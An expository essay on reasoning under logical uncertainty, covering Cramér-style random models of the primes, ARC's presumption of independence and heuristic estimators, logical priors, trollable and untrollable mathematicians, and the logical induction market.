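Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes the announcement's description of the problem as asking for "optimal control on the count of prime numbers". The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the theorem in Alpöge's files is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis. Two of the programs that checked the proof have themselves been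 proved unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by 25 November others had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines. The proof shows that Denjoy was right about the size of M(x), but it does not show that μ resembles coin flips in other ways.

Treating M(x) as a sum of coin flips also correctly suggests that a stronger conjecture, which would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, is false. In 1897, after checking the first 10,000 values, Franz Mertens conjectured that M(x) always lies between −√x and √x for x above 1. A sum of coin flips would go outside these bounds infinitely often, with a chance of about 1 in 5 at any particular large x. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985. They did not identify a value of x where it fails, and Greg Hurst's 2016 computation found none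 up to 10¹⁶.

Someone who judged the Mertens conjecture only by the cases checked so far would have been almost certain that it was true, but it is false. Denjoy's model overestimates how large the sums get. Coin flips would almost certainly have broken the limit long before 10¹⁶, and the real sums did not. An agent that trusted the model would have answered both questions correctly, but it would have lost money betting on how soon the first failure would appear.

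### Independent until someone finds a reason

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, propose a "presumption of independence". An agent that knows nothing about how two events are related should treat them as independent, and revise its estimate if it finds a connection. They credit the idea to a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao added that when there is an obvious connection but no sign of any other, one should allow for that connection and otherwise assume independence. The correction for twin primes follows this rule.

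Their longest example is Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so it is possible to see how well the presumption would have done. Take n = 4 and suppose that b is no larger than a. The sum a⁴ + b⁴ then lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴, a range containing a⁴ numbers. Of these, a can be written as a⁴ + b⁴, and about 0.19a are fourth powers. If these properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for a given a is about

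a × 0.19a / a⁴ = 0.19/a².

Adding this up over all values of a, and rounding the number of fourth powers down each time, gives a 2.8% chance that there is any solution. Christiano and colleagues then revise the figure as they notice things that it ignored:

| What they notice | Chance of a solution for n = 4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another, so only new ones should count | 1.4% |
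| Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

None of these corrections changes the estimate much. Checking more small values of a soon raises the chance that there are no solutions to 99.99%.

For n = 3, however, the expected number of solutions for a given a is proportional to 1/a. These terms add up to infinity, so the presumption gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. It predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, but there are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. This is because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a particular formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. An agent that learns this should lower its probability that a solution exists from 1 to 0.

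A prediction that solutions are rare can be right even when nobody has found one. The presumption of independence predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has infinitely many solutions in positive integers, spread very thinly. Euler conjectured in 1769 that it has none. Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest solution, with d = 422,481.

Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory to get a rough idea of how widely the method applies. They thought they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures, including about 30% from Cramér's model alone. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because they themselves judged which arguments were convincing.

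### What a formal estimator would need

Someone who already knows the answer can usually find a plausible correction that leads to it. Christiano and colleagues point out that if we could add any true fact about the primes to Cramér's model and treat everything else as random, we could reach any conclusion. They therefore want a program that can check such arguments by fixed rules, as a proof checker checks proofs.

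They call this program a heuristic estimator. It takes a mathematical quantity and any number of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. If it has no arguments to go on, it still has to give an estimate. For a yes-or-no statement, the quantity is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so the best guess is a probability. A good estimator should have at least these properties:

- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
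- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates, and its estimate of twice a quantity is twice its estimate.
- If an argument proves that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is at least 0, whatever other arguments it receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that two quantities are related, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

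In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Two of them are still informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think that quantities are related.

An estimator can easily satisfy some of the properties and fail others. Suppose an estimator always returns the midpoint between the highest and lowest values consistent with the arguments. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything else about them, its estimate is 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of the four is 1 and the rest are 0, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

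Assuming that everything is independent can give the wrong probability when events are correlated. Christiano and colleagues describe a small logic circuit with three random inputs. It outputs a 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates outputs a 1. Each of these gates appears to output a 1 with probability 3/8, so if the two gates were independent, the circuit would output a 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. But the gates share an input and usually agree, so the true probability is lower, at 25%.

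The obvious remedy is to keep track of the connections that arguments point out and presume independence everywhere else. The estimates can then contradict each other. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that all three are always equal. One argument shows that A equals B, and another shows that B equals C. An estimator that records only these two connections takes the average of AB and the average of BC to be 1, but still takes the average of AC to be 0. Its estimate for the average of (A − B + C)² is therefore

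3 − 2 × 1 − 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 = −1,

although a square can never be negative. In this case the estimator could easily work out that A equals C. But one that worked out every consequence of its arguments would be doing the full calculation that it was supposed to avoid. The best attempt that Christiano and colleagues had in 2022, which passed estimates of selected correlations through a calculation one step at a time, could also give a negative estimate for a square.

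### Coincidences, explanations and sampling

Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) examines estimators for logic circuits, concentrating on the rules about sums and proofs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it gives an estimate of 0.5 but also estimates that seeing a certain argument would on average raise this to 0.6, its estimate should already have been 0.6.

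Presuming independence is safer if large departures from it always have an explanation that someone could find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed, as a "no-coincidence principle", that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be some explanation.

Chebyshev noticed a real case of this kind in 1853. Odd primes leave a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. One would expect the two remainders to be equally common, but 3 is usually ahead. Below a million it leads by 39,322 to 39,175. This happens because the even split applies to primes and their powers counted together. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so more of the primes have to leave a remainder of 3 to compensate. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence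 principle*, the known proof of this bias relies on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein reports that Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The proof of the bias needs that hypothesis and one other assumption, that the zeros of these functions are not related to each other in certain ways.

The no-coincidence principle is too vague to prove or refute, so in 2025 the Alignment Research Center proposed a version for reversible circuits. A circuit of this kind takes a string of 3n bits and returns another, and it never gives the same output for two different inputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end this way, and for a randomly shuffled circuit each has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing such an output. If these events are independent, the probability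 that none of them happens is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 this probability is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property for a reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns final zeros into ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts every circuit with the property when given some reasonably short hint about it, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the hint. The hint doesn't have to be a proof. It could be the observation that the circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and ignores them when it scrambles the rest. There are then only 2ⁿ separate chances for an output to end in n zeros, and the probability that none does rises from 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ to about 1/e, or 37%. The checker should accept this hint even though most such circuits don't have the property.

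If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever no input to a circuit gives a certain result, there is a short proof that none does. Most complexity theorists doubt that claim. De Bona's *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) argues that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. The Alignment Research Center suspects that if the conjecture is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having the property by pure chance.

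The Alignment Research Center aims to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) explains that such failures may be too rare to appear in random tests, but an estimator that works from a network's internal structure might still detect them. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the center's researchers now have an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple neural network with random weights, using less computation than sampling needs for the same accuracy. The algorithm builds on the 2022 method of tracking correlations. The researchers conjecture that something similar is possible for networks of every design. But training gives a network structure that random weights lack, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type".

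The post also gives an example in which such an estimator treats evidence very differently from sampling. It estimates the average of the Liouville function over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. This function, a relative of μ, is +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. If someone checks 1,000 of the numbers at random and gets +1 for 600 and −1 for 400, sampling gives an estimate of 200/1,000 = 0.2. The organisation's method presumes that the unchecked values are independent and average zero, so its estimate is 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002.

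A split of 600 to 400 would occur by chance less than once in a billion samples, so almost anyone would suspect that the unchecked numbers lean the same way. The Alignment Research Center expects such a pattern to have a reason, which someone could find and give to the estimator as an argument. Christiano and colleagues agree that evidence from examples should eventually outweigh a presumption of independence. If twin primes stopped appearing, they would stop betting on more. They leave this kind of learning out of their estimator because they want to formalise the other part of the reasoning separately. An agent that had to bet on the next number before anyone had found the reason would do better relying on the sample.

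## Treating mathematics as a whole as drawn at random

An agent that makes a separate random draw for each unknown fact has to work out how the facts are connected. It can avoid this by treating all of arithmetic as the result of a single random draw that settles every sentence.

A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. Exactly one complete theory is true of the whole numbers. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that the usual axioms leave infinitely many complete theories open, which agree on every theorem and differ on sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The priors in this section assign probabilities as if a random process had picked the true theory.

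### Gaifman's theorem

In 1964 Haim Gaifman proved that a coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences is equivalent to a random choice of complete theory. To prove one direction, suppose a random process picks a complete theory, and let P(A) be the probability that the theory contains A. Every complete theory contains exactly one of A and not-A, so P(A) + P(not-A) = 1, and the other rules of coherence follow in the same way.

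We can also start from the probabilities and recover the random choice. Suppose the axioms settle neither U nor V, and an agent gives 0.6 to U, 0.5 to V and 0.4 to both being true. The complete theories then fall into four groups, with total weights of 0.4 for those containing both sentences, 0.2 for only U, 0.1 for only V and 0.3 for neither. If the agent had given just 0.05 to both being true, the last group would need a weight of −0.05, which is impossible, so the probabilities would be incoherent. Each further sentence splits every group in two. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) prove in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* that this splitting can continue forever, even in a richer logic that can also describe properties and functions. Any contradiction involves only finitely many sentences, so the splitting never puts weight on an inconsistent theory.

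Every complete theory that contains the axioms also contains all their theorems, so a coherent agent gives every theorem a probability of 1 and cannot be unsure of any digit of π. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, describe coherent probabilities as what a reasoner might believe after thinking forever. An agent with limited time can only approximate them.

### Drawing a theory one sentence at a time

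Abram Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), describes a random process that builds a complete theory:

1. Start with the axioms, or with an empty list.
2. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely.
3. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything on the list, and otherwise throw it away.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue for ever.

The probability of a sentence is the probability that the process ever keeps it. A theorem never contradicts the list, so the process eventually keeps it, and its probability is 1. If the process has kept A, and A implies B, it can never keep not-B, so it must eventually keep B. B is therefore at least as probable as A.

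Suppose the process can draw only four sentences. One is a law, L, which says that every number has some property F. Another is F(0), which says that 0 has the property, and the other two are the negations of these. Each draw gives L or not-L with probability 0.2 each, and F(0) or not-F(0) with probability 0.3 each. If L comes first, the law is true. If F(0) comes first, L and not-L are still equally likely to come next. If either negation comes first, L is false. So

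P(L) = 0.2 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.35.

Similarly, P(F(0)) = 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.6. An agent that learns F(0) should raise the probability of the law to 0.35/0.6, or about 0.58.

Demski's process also gives a positive probability to a law about infinitely many numbers, because the law is itself a sentence that can come up on the first draw. If it has a one in a million chance of doing so, its probability is at least one in a million. If the agent instead tossed a separate fair coin for each number to decide whether the law held for it, the probability that the law held for the first twenty would be less than one in a million. The probability that it held for every number would be zero, which no amount of evidence could raise.

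The process cannot run as described, because no program can always tell whether a list of sentences is consistent. A program can search for a contradiction, but one may exist that it hasn't found yet. Demski's approximation to P(A) works in rounds. In round t, it draws sentences until it gets either A or not-A. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for time t and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. The estimate of P(A) is the share of rounds that end with A. As t grows, rounds are less likely to contain an undetected contradiction, so the estimate approaches P(A). But no program can calculate, for every sentence, how many rounds it takes to get within 0.1 of P(A).

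A round with a hidden contradiction produces an impossible possible world. If the googolth digit of π is a 3, a short search will not rule out a list in which it is a 7. Because the approximation includes such lists, it can give the digit a probability between 0 and 1. Demski adds that if the proof of a law from the evidence is too long to find, the approximation should still tend to raise the law's probability as more of its instances turn out to be true.

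### Becoming certain of a law

Demski admits that an agent's probability for the law need not approach 1, however many instances the agent sees. For example, the consistency of the usual axioms for whole numbers amounts to the law that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from them. The axioms prove this for each particular number, so every instance has a probability of 1 from the start and the agent learns nothing by conditioning on it. But the axioms do not prove the law itself, so its negation is consistent with them and the process sometimes keeps the negation. If the law starts with a probability of 0.7, its probability is still 0.7 after the agent has checked every instance.

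Hutter and colleagues prove that an agent's confidence in a law approaches 1 as it sees more instances exactly when two conditions hold:

- The law has a positive probability.
- The probability that the first n instances are all true approaches the probability of the law as n grows.

They call the second requirement the Gaifman condition. It rules out worlds where every number that has a name obeys the law but some nameless extra number does not. To show that a suitable prior exists, they list all the sentences that are true in at least one world without nameless objects. They pick one such world for each sentence and give it a weight of 1/2 for the first sentence, 1/6 for the second, and 1/(i(i + 1)) for the ith. These weights add up to 1. If a law is tenth on the list, its probability is at least 1/110. Suppose its probability is exactly 1/110, and the agent has checked enough instances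 to reduce the total weight of the remaining worlds where the law fails to 1/1,100. The law's probability is then (1/110)/(1/110 + 1/1,100), or about 91%, and it approaches 100% as the agent rules out more of these worlds.

This prior shows what is possible, but it is even harder to use than Demski's, because no program can produce the list of sentences. The Gaifman condition is also very strong for arithmetic. Because every whole number has a name, the condition rules out every theory of arithmetic except the true one, so the agent must be certain of every arithmetic truth, including those the axioms do not prove. The agent can be unsure only about other matters, such as which numbers have an undefined property F.

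Programs cannot get around this by learning simple laws first. *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a proof by Will Sawin and Demski about two kinds of sentence. In the first kind, every number passes some test that a program can carry out, as in Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the second, for every number there is another that stands in some checkable relation to it, as in the twin prime conjecture that there is always a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. Sawin and Demski assume a few other plausible conditions and show that if a program's probabilities approach 1 for every true sentence of the first kind, they will end up close to 0 for some true sentences of the second kind.

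### Patterns that show up before the proofs

Demski's process can learn laws but handles percentages badly. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* describes a problem that Paul Christiano raised at a workshop in December 2013. Suppose an agent learns that exactly nine of ten otherwise unrelated sentences are true. As Demski's process draws each sentence, it is equally likely to keep the sentence or its negation, until one of the ten turns out to be false and the rest must be true. The first of the ten to come up is therefore false with probability 1/2, and the fifth with probability 1/32. Shorter sentences tend to come up first, so they are more likely to be the false one.

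In Hahn's version there are 10¹⁰⁰ sentences, 90% of them true. The process in effect tosses a fair coin for each of roughly the first 2 × 10⁹⁹ sentences it draws, by which time it has used up all the false ones. A sentence about a small number will almost certainly be among these early draws, so it gets a probability of about 0.5 when it should get 0.9. The same is true of a sentence about an enormous number that has a short description. One remedy suggested at the workshop was to tell the agent that a sentence drawn by the process has a 90% chance of being true, but ordinary arithmetic cannot refer to the process.

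Garrabrant and colleagues were instead concerned that an approximation that eventually becomes coherent can be useless until then. For example, it could give any probability to a claim about a digit of π until it had computed that digit. Their standard, inductive coherence, requires the probabilities to reflect certain patterns sooner. Suppose a fast program prints theorems whose proofs soon become too long to find. The probability that the approximation gives the nth theorem at its nth stage must still approach 1 as n grows. Similarly, if a fast program prints sentences in groups of three, and exactly one sentence in each group is true, the sum of the probabilities given to the nth group at the nth stage must approach 1.

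They meet this standard by changing Demski's process so that it draws programs instead of sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process keeps the whole list if it is consistent with what it already has. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits this change to Benja Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Each draw has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of producing a given k-bit program, so a given 10-bit program has a 99% chance of being drawn within 5,000 draws. If a program prints only theorems, nothing consistent with the axioms can contradict it, so the approximation will accept its whole list after finding the contradictions in the programs that came before it. The original process would have to draw each of these theorems separately.

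The new method recognises patterns at an early stage, but each stage takes an enormous amount of computation. The tenth stage uses 1,024 random strings of 1,024 bits each and calculates an exact probability over every possible combination of them. The number of combinations has more than 300,000 digits.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that inductive coherence also does not require an agent to give the googolth digit of π a 1/10 chance of being a 7. It covers patterns in which sentences are theorems and which exclude one another, but not patterns in how often something happens. The later criterion of logical induction does cover frequencies. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that drawing programs also does not make the prior as good at learning from observations as one might hope, though the argument is a proof sketch that its author admits has a gap.

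### How to troll a mathematician

When Fallenstein proposed giving equal weights to the remaining worlds, a commenter asked whether the agent's probabilities would settle down as it proved more theorems. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) shows that they need not. Someone who chooses which theorems to prove to an agent can push its probability for an undecided sentence up and down as often as they like, without ever telling it anything false. Demski calls this trolling. The simplest version of the proof, which is mainly Garrabrant's, makes four assumptions:

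- A program can calculate any of the agent's probabilities.
- The probabilities respect truth tables, though they need not give every theorem a probability of 1.
- No theorem has a probability of 0.
- The agent learns a theorem by conditioning on it.

Let x be the undecided sentence. The troll first looks for a theorem t that the agent thinks is no more than 50% likely if x is true. Such a theorem must exist. Otherwise, assuming x, the agent would give every theorem a probability above 50% and every refutable sentence a probability below 50%, because the negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem. A program could then calculate these probabilities to sort provable sentences from refutable ones, which no program can do reliably.

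The troll proves "if x then t", which follows from t, without telling the agent that t is true. Suppose the agent gives x a probability of 0.5, and t a probability of 0.4 if x is true. The worlds where x and t are both true then have a weight of 0.2, those where x is true and t is false have 0.3, and those where x is false have 0.5. The proof rules out the worlds where x is true and t is false, so the probability of x falls to 0.2/0.7, or 29%. To raise it again, the troll uses the same method on not-x.

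| The troll proves | How likely the agent thought the theorem was | P(x) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 50% |
| If x then t₁ | 0.4 if x is true | 29% |
| If x then t₂ | 0.5 if x is true | 17% |
| If not-x then t₃ | 0.25 if x is false | 44% |
| If not-x then t₄ | 0.1 if x is false | 89% |

Each step changes the odds of x by at least a factor of two, so ten steps down from even odds would leave x with a probability below 0.1%. If x is undecidable, the troll can continue forever. If x can be proved or refuted, the troll can make the agent almost certain of the wrong answer until someone finds the proof or refutation.

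The trick depends on the troll leaving out a proof of t itself. Suppose that in the first step the agent had also given t a probability of 0.4 if x was false. A proof of t would then have deleted worlds where x is true and worlds where x is false, leaving a weight of 0.2 on each group, and the probability of x would have stayed at 50%.

Demski gives a real example of the same effect. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball can be cut into a few pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. A person who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. This becomes a problem when someone selects many such consequences. Demski was less worried about hostile outsiders than about agents that mislead themselves by the order in which they look for proofs. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* argues that a troll with little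 computing power can also succeed, because it doesn't need to halve the odds each time. If the agent thinks each theorem is 99% likely given x, 69 of them are enough to halve the odds.

The main theorem in the same essay shows that an agent is still trollable if it conditions on "t is provable" instead of on t. Demski had hoped this change would avoid such problems. An agent planning ahead might endorse this way of learning before it knew which proofs it would see. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski called the underlying model of limited reasoners "highly questionable".

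### Treating the announcements as random too

Someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that the agent was going wrong by ignoring how the troll chose the proofs. A person who sees only blue balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether the balls are a random sample or somebody is picking them out. Demski did not know how to build a prior that accounts for how evidence is selected. In 2018 Sam Eisenstat found one that does so to some extent. Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* and then in hand-drawn pictures in *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*.

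Eisenstat used Demski's original process with two changes. First, the process throws out a sentence only if truth tables show that it contradicts the list. A program can always check this, so the agent's probabilities can be calculated to any desired accuracy. Second, the agent treats the order of the draws as the order in which it will learn the sentences. When someone proves "if x then t", Eisenstat's agent conditions on this sentence being the next one drawn, rather than on its being somewhere on the list, as an ordinary agent would.

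This keeps the probability of x within fixed limits while x is undecided. Let μ(x) be the chance of drawing x when nothing rules it out. However many implications the agent has seen, x could still be drawn next, so its probability is at least μ(x). Not-x could also be drawn next, so the probability of x is at most 1 − μ(not-x).

For example, suppose that each draw gives x or not-x with probability 1/4 each, t₁ or not-t₁ with 1/8 each, t₂ or not-t₂ with 1/16 each, and so on, with a negligible share for all other sentences. A troll then proves "if x then t₁", "if x then t₂" and so on. An ordinary agent and Eisenstat's agent start with the same beliefs but respond very differently:

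| Implications proved | P(x), ordinary agent | P(x), Eisenstat's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 20% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| No limit | approaches 0 | approaches 35% |

For Eisenstat's agent, "if x then t₁" counts against x only because not-t₁ might come up before x does. This is a real possibility for t₁, but sentences about t₁₀ are so rare that x or not-x will almost certainly come up first, so "if x then t₁₀" makes hardly any difference. This is also why the agent's probabilities converge. Their limits depend on which sentences it eventually learns, but not on the order. If it eventually learns every theorem, those limits are fully coherent.

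The agent only pretends that proofs arrive at random, and it is protected even if a troll chooses them. Eisenstat's prior therefore applies pretended randomness to the agent's future evidence as well as to mathematics. It also gives weight to impossible possible worlds, because a list that passes the truth-table test may still contradict arithmetic.

The protection is weak for most sentences. The values of μ add up to 1, so no more than 100 sentences can have a μ of 1% or more. A troll may be able to push the probability of any other sentence below 1%. If a sentence and its negation each have a μ of one in a trillion, the limits on its probability are almost useless. Another reader objected that this treats similar sentences differently. In a list such as F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, only a few can have much protection, even if there is no mathematical reason to single them out.

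Eisenstat's agent also never learns that somebody is choosing what it sees. It always expects the next sentence to be a fresh draw with the same chances as before. If a troll showed it a thousand blue blocks from a pile that it believed was half red, it would still give the next block a 50% chance of being red. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* extends the prior so that the agent can come to trust particular programs and rule out sequences that conflict with their output. Demski still considered logical induction, which is not exactly a Bayesian method, "the gold standard for logical uncertainty".

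## When a fixed sequence may be treated as random

Champernowne's constant, 0.123456789101112…, is normal, so in the long run a tenth of its digits are 4s. An agent that gives each digit a 1/10 chance of being a 4 will still lose money betting against anyone who works out the digits. For example, the whole numbers with up to 98 digits fill about 98% of the first googol decimal places, and 99-digit numbers fill the rest, so a page of long division shows that the googolth digit is a 4. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for finding the digits of π.

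An agent is therefore justified in treating a sequence as random only if it knows the right long-run frequency and no one with the same resources could find a pattern to bet on.

### Patterns that a test can afford to find

Garrabrant and colleagues made this standard precise for sequences of statements that are each provable or refutable. A test goes through the statements in order and gives each one a weight between 0 and 1. The simplest tests use only 0 and 1, so they pick out some statements and ignore the rest. The weights must add up to infinity, which prevents a test from stopping after a lucky start. Let tᵢ be 1 if the ith statement is true and 0 if it is false, and let wᵢ be its weight. The test then measures

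(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

which is the share of true statements among those it picked. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, relative to a class of tests, if this share approaches p for every test in the class. If someone tossed a biased coin to decide each statement, the resulting sequence would pass with probability 1.

A natural class consists of the tests that run in polynomial time, meaning that they take time at most some fixed power of n on the nth statement. The sequence "the nth digit of Champernowne's constant is a 4" does not count as random for this class, because a fast program can compute each digit. A test can therefore select exactly the 4s, and the share of true statements among those it selects is 1 instead of 1/10.

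The sequence "the nth digit of π is a 7" fails for the same reason, because computers can find the nth digit of π in polynomial time. A better candidate uses only the digits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with the nth at position 10ⁿ. The time that known methods need to find a digit grows roughly in proportion to its position, so for this sequence it outgrows any fixed power of n. The googolth digit of π is the hundredth in this sequence. If there is no shortcut for finding these digits and no other pattern in them, which nobody has proved, the sequence passes with frequency 1/10. Garrabrant and colleagues use digits whose positions grow even faster, and they also have to assume that no fast test can predict them.

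### The Benford test

A year before they published this definition, some of the same researchers proposed a test for any method of assigning probabilities to logical facts. The test, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015), used the numbers 3↑ⁿ3. The first is 3³ = 27, the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is the tower of 3s that Fallenstein used as a limit on sentence length. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would ever know the first digit of the third number.

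All these numbers are powers of 3, and their first digits provably follow Benford's law, under which the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The number 3ᵏ begins with a 1 when the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3 is less than log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. Since log₁₀ 3 is irrational, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1% of powers of 3 begin with a 1. Six of the first twenty do, the smallest being 19,683.

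A method passes the Benford test if, within a limited running time, its probability for "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows. This is the right answer only if, as Garrabrant and colleagues assume, the first digits of these numbers are distributed like those of other powers of 3 and no quick calculation predicts them better.

A programmer could pass the test by typing in 0.301, so they also define a general version. It covers every sequence that they call an irreducible pattern. Suppose a program k bits long picks out m statements from the sequence. The share of true ones must then differ from p by less than

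c × k × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is the same for every program. This is about as far as the results of m coin tosses stray from their expected share. The definition is stricter than the one for pseudorandomness because it limits how slowly the share may approach p.

Their algorithm passes the general test by searching for a suitable reference class. Suppose it has to assign a probability to "N is prime", where N is near a googol, ends in 7 and is not divisible by 3, and it has already determined whether many numbers of similar size are prime. For each candidate probability, a challenger picks a class that contains N, and a defender replies with another. The candidate does well if it is close to the share of primes among the numbers that are in both classes.

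The challenger can contest a probability of 1/230 by picking the numbers near N that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and are not multiples of 3. About 1 in 61 of these are prime, and the defender has no simple reply that brings the share down to 1 in 230. If the proposed probability is 1/61, the challenger might pick all numbers near N, but the defender can reply with the narrower class, where the share is 1/61. The algorithm penalises both sides for classes that take a long program to describe, so neither can easily win with a class invented to fit the answer.

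Garrabrant and colleagues did not know whether the algorithm's probabilities converge for statements that nobody can prove or refute. They asked whether one method could both pass the general test and approach coherent probabilities. Logical induction, which they published in 2016, learns frequencies, and its probabilities become coherent in the limit.

### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market:

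1. On each day n, the agent sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
2. A slow prover publishes theorems. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at the agent's prices. Each trader is a program that works out its strategy for day n in polynomial time.
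4. An accountant values each trader's cash and shares in every world that is consistent, by truth tables, with the theorems published so far.

Many of these worlds are impossible possible worlds, which count until the prover rules them out.

A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how far its value can fall in any of these worlds, but no limit to how high it can rise. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the prover publishes the theorem on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares that are worthless in some remaining worlds. From day 10, every share is worth $1 in all of them, so the trader gains 50 cents a day for ever, having never risked more than $4.50.

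Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. Ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the prover publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

An agent is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices. This standard is weaker than the one in the sure-loss argument, and an agent with limited time can meet it. A bookmaker who knows the googolth digit of π can still win a few cents from the agent. To show that the agent is irrational by this standard, the bookmaker would need a polynomial-time method whose winnings grow without limit.

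### Setting prices that no trader can exploit

It is not obvious that such prices exist, because the traders respond to whatever prices the agent sets. For example, a statement could be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought shares in it below 50 cents and sold them at 50 cents or more, the trader would buy or sell at every price the agent could set. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do nothing at some price in between.

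Suppose that one trader orders 2 × (0.9 − p) shares in a statement when the price is p dollars, and a second orders 0.3 − p, where a negative order is a sale. Together they order 2.1 − 3p shares, which is zero when the price is $0.70. At that price, the first trader buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4, so the agent risks nothing.

With many statements, the agent could adjust all the prices together, raising each price when the traders want to buy and lowering it when they want to sell. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices would not change under this rule. At those prices, the traders as a group buy shares only at $1 and sell them only at $0, so they cannot profit in any world.

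The full algorithm uses this idea against every polynomial-time trader at once:

1. On day n, it takes the first n traders from a list of them all.
2. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget. It does this separately for budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.
3. It combines them all into one large trading firm, in which the kth trader with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2.
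4. It searches for prices at which the firm would gain no more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, whichever statements are true.

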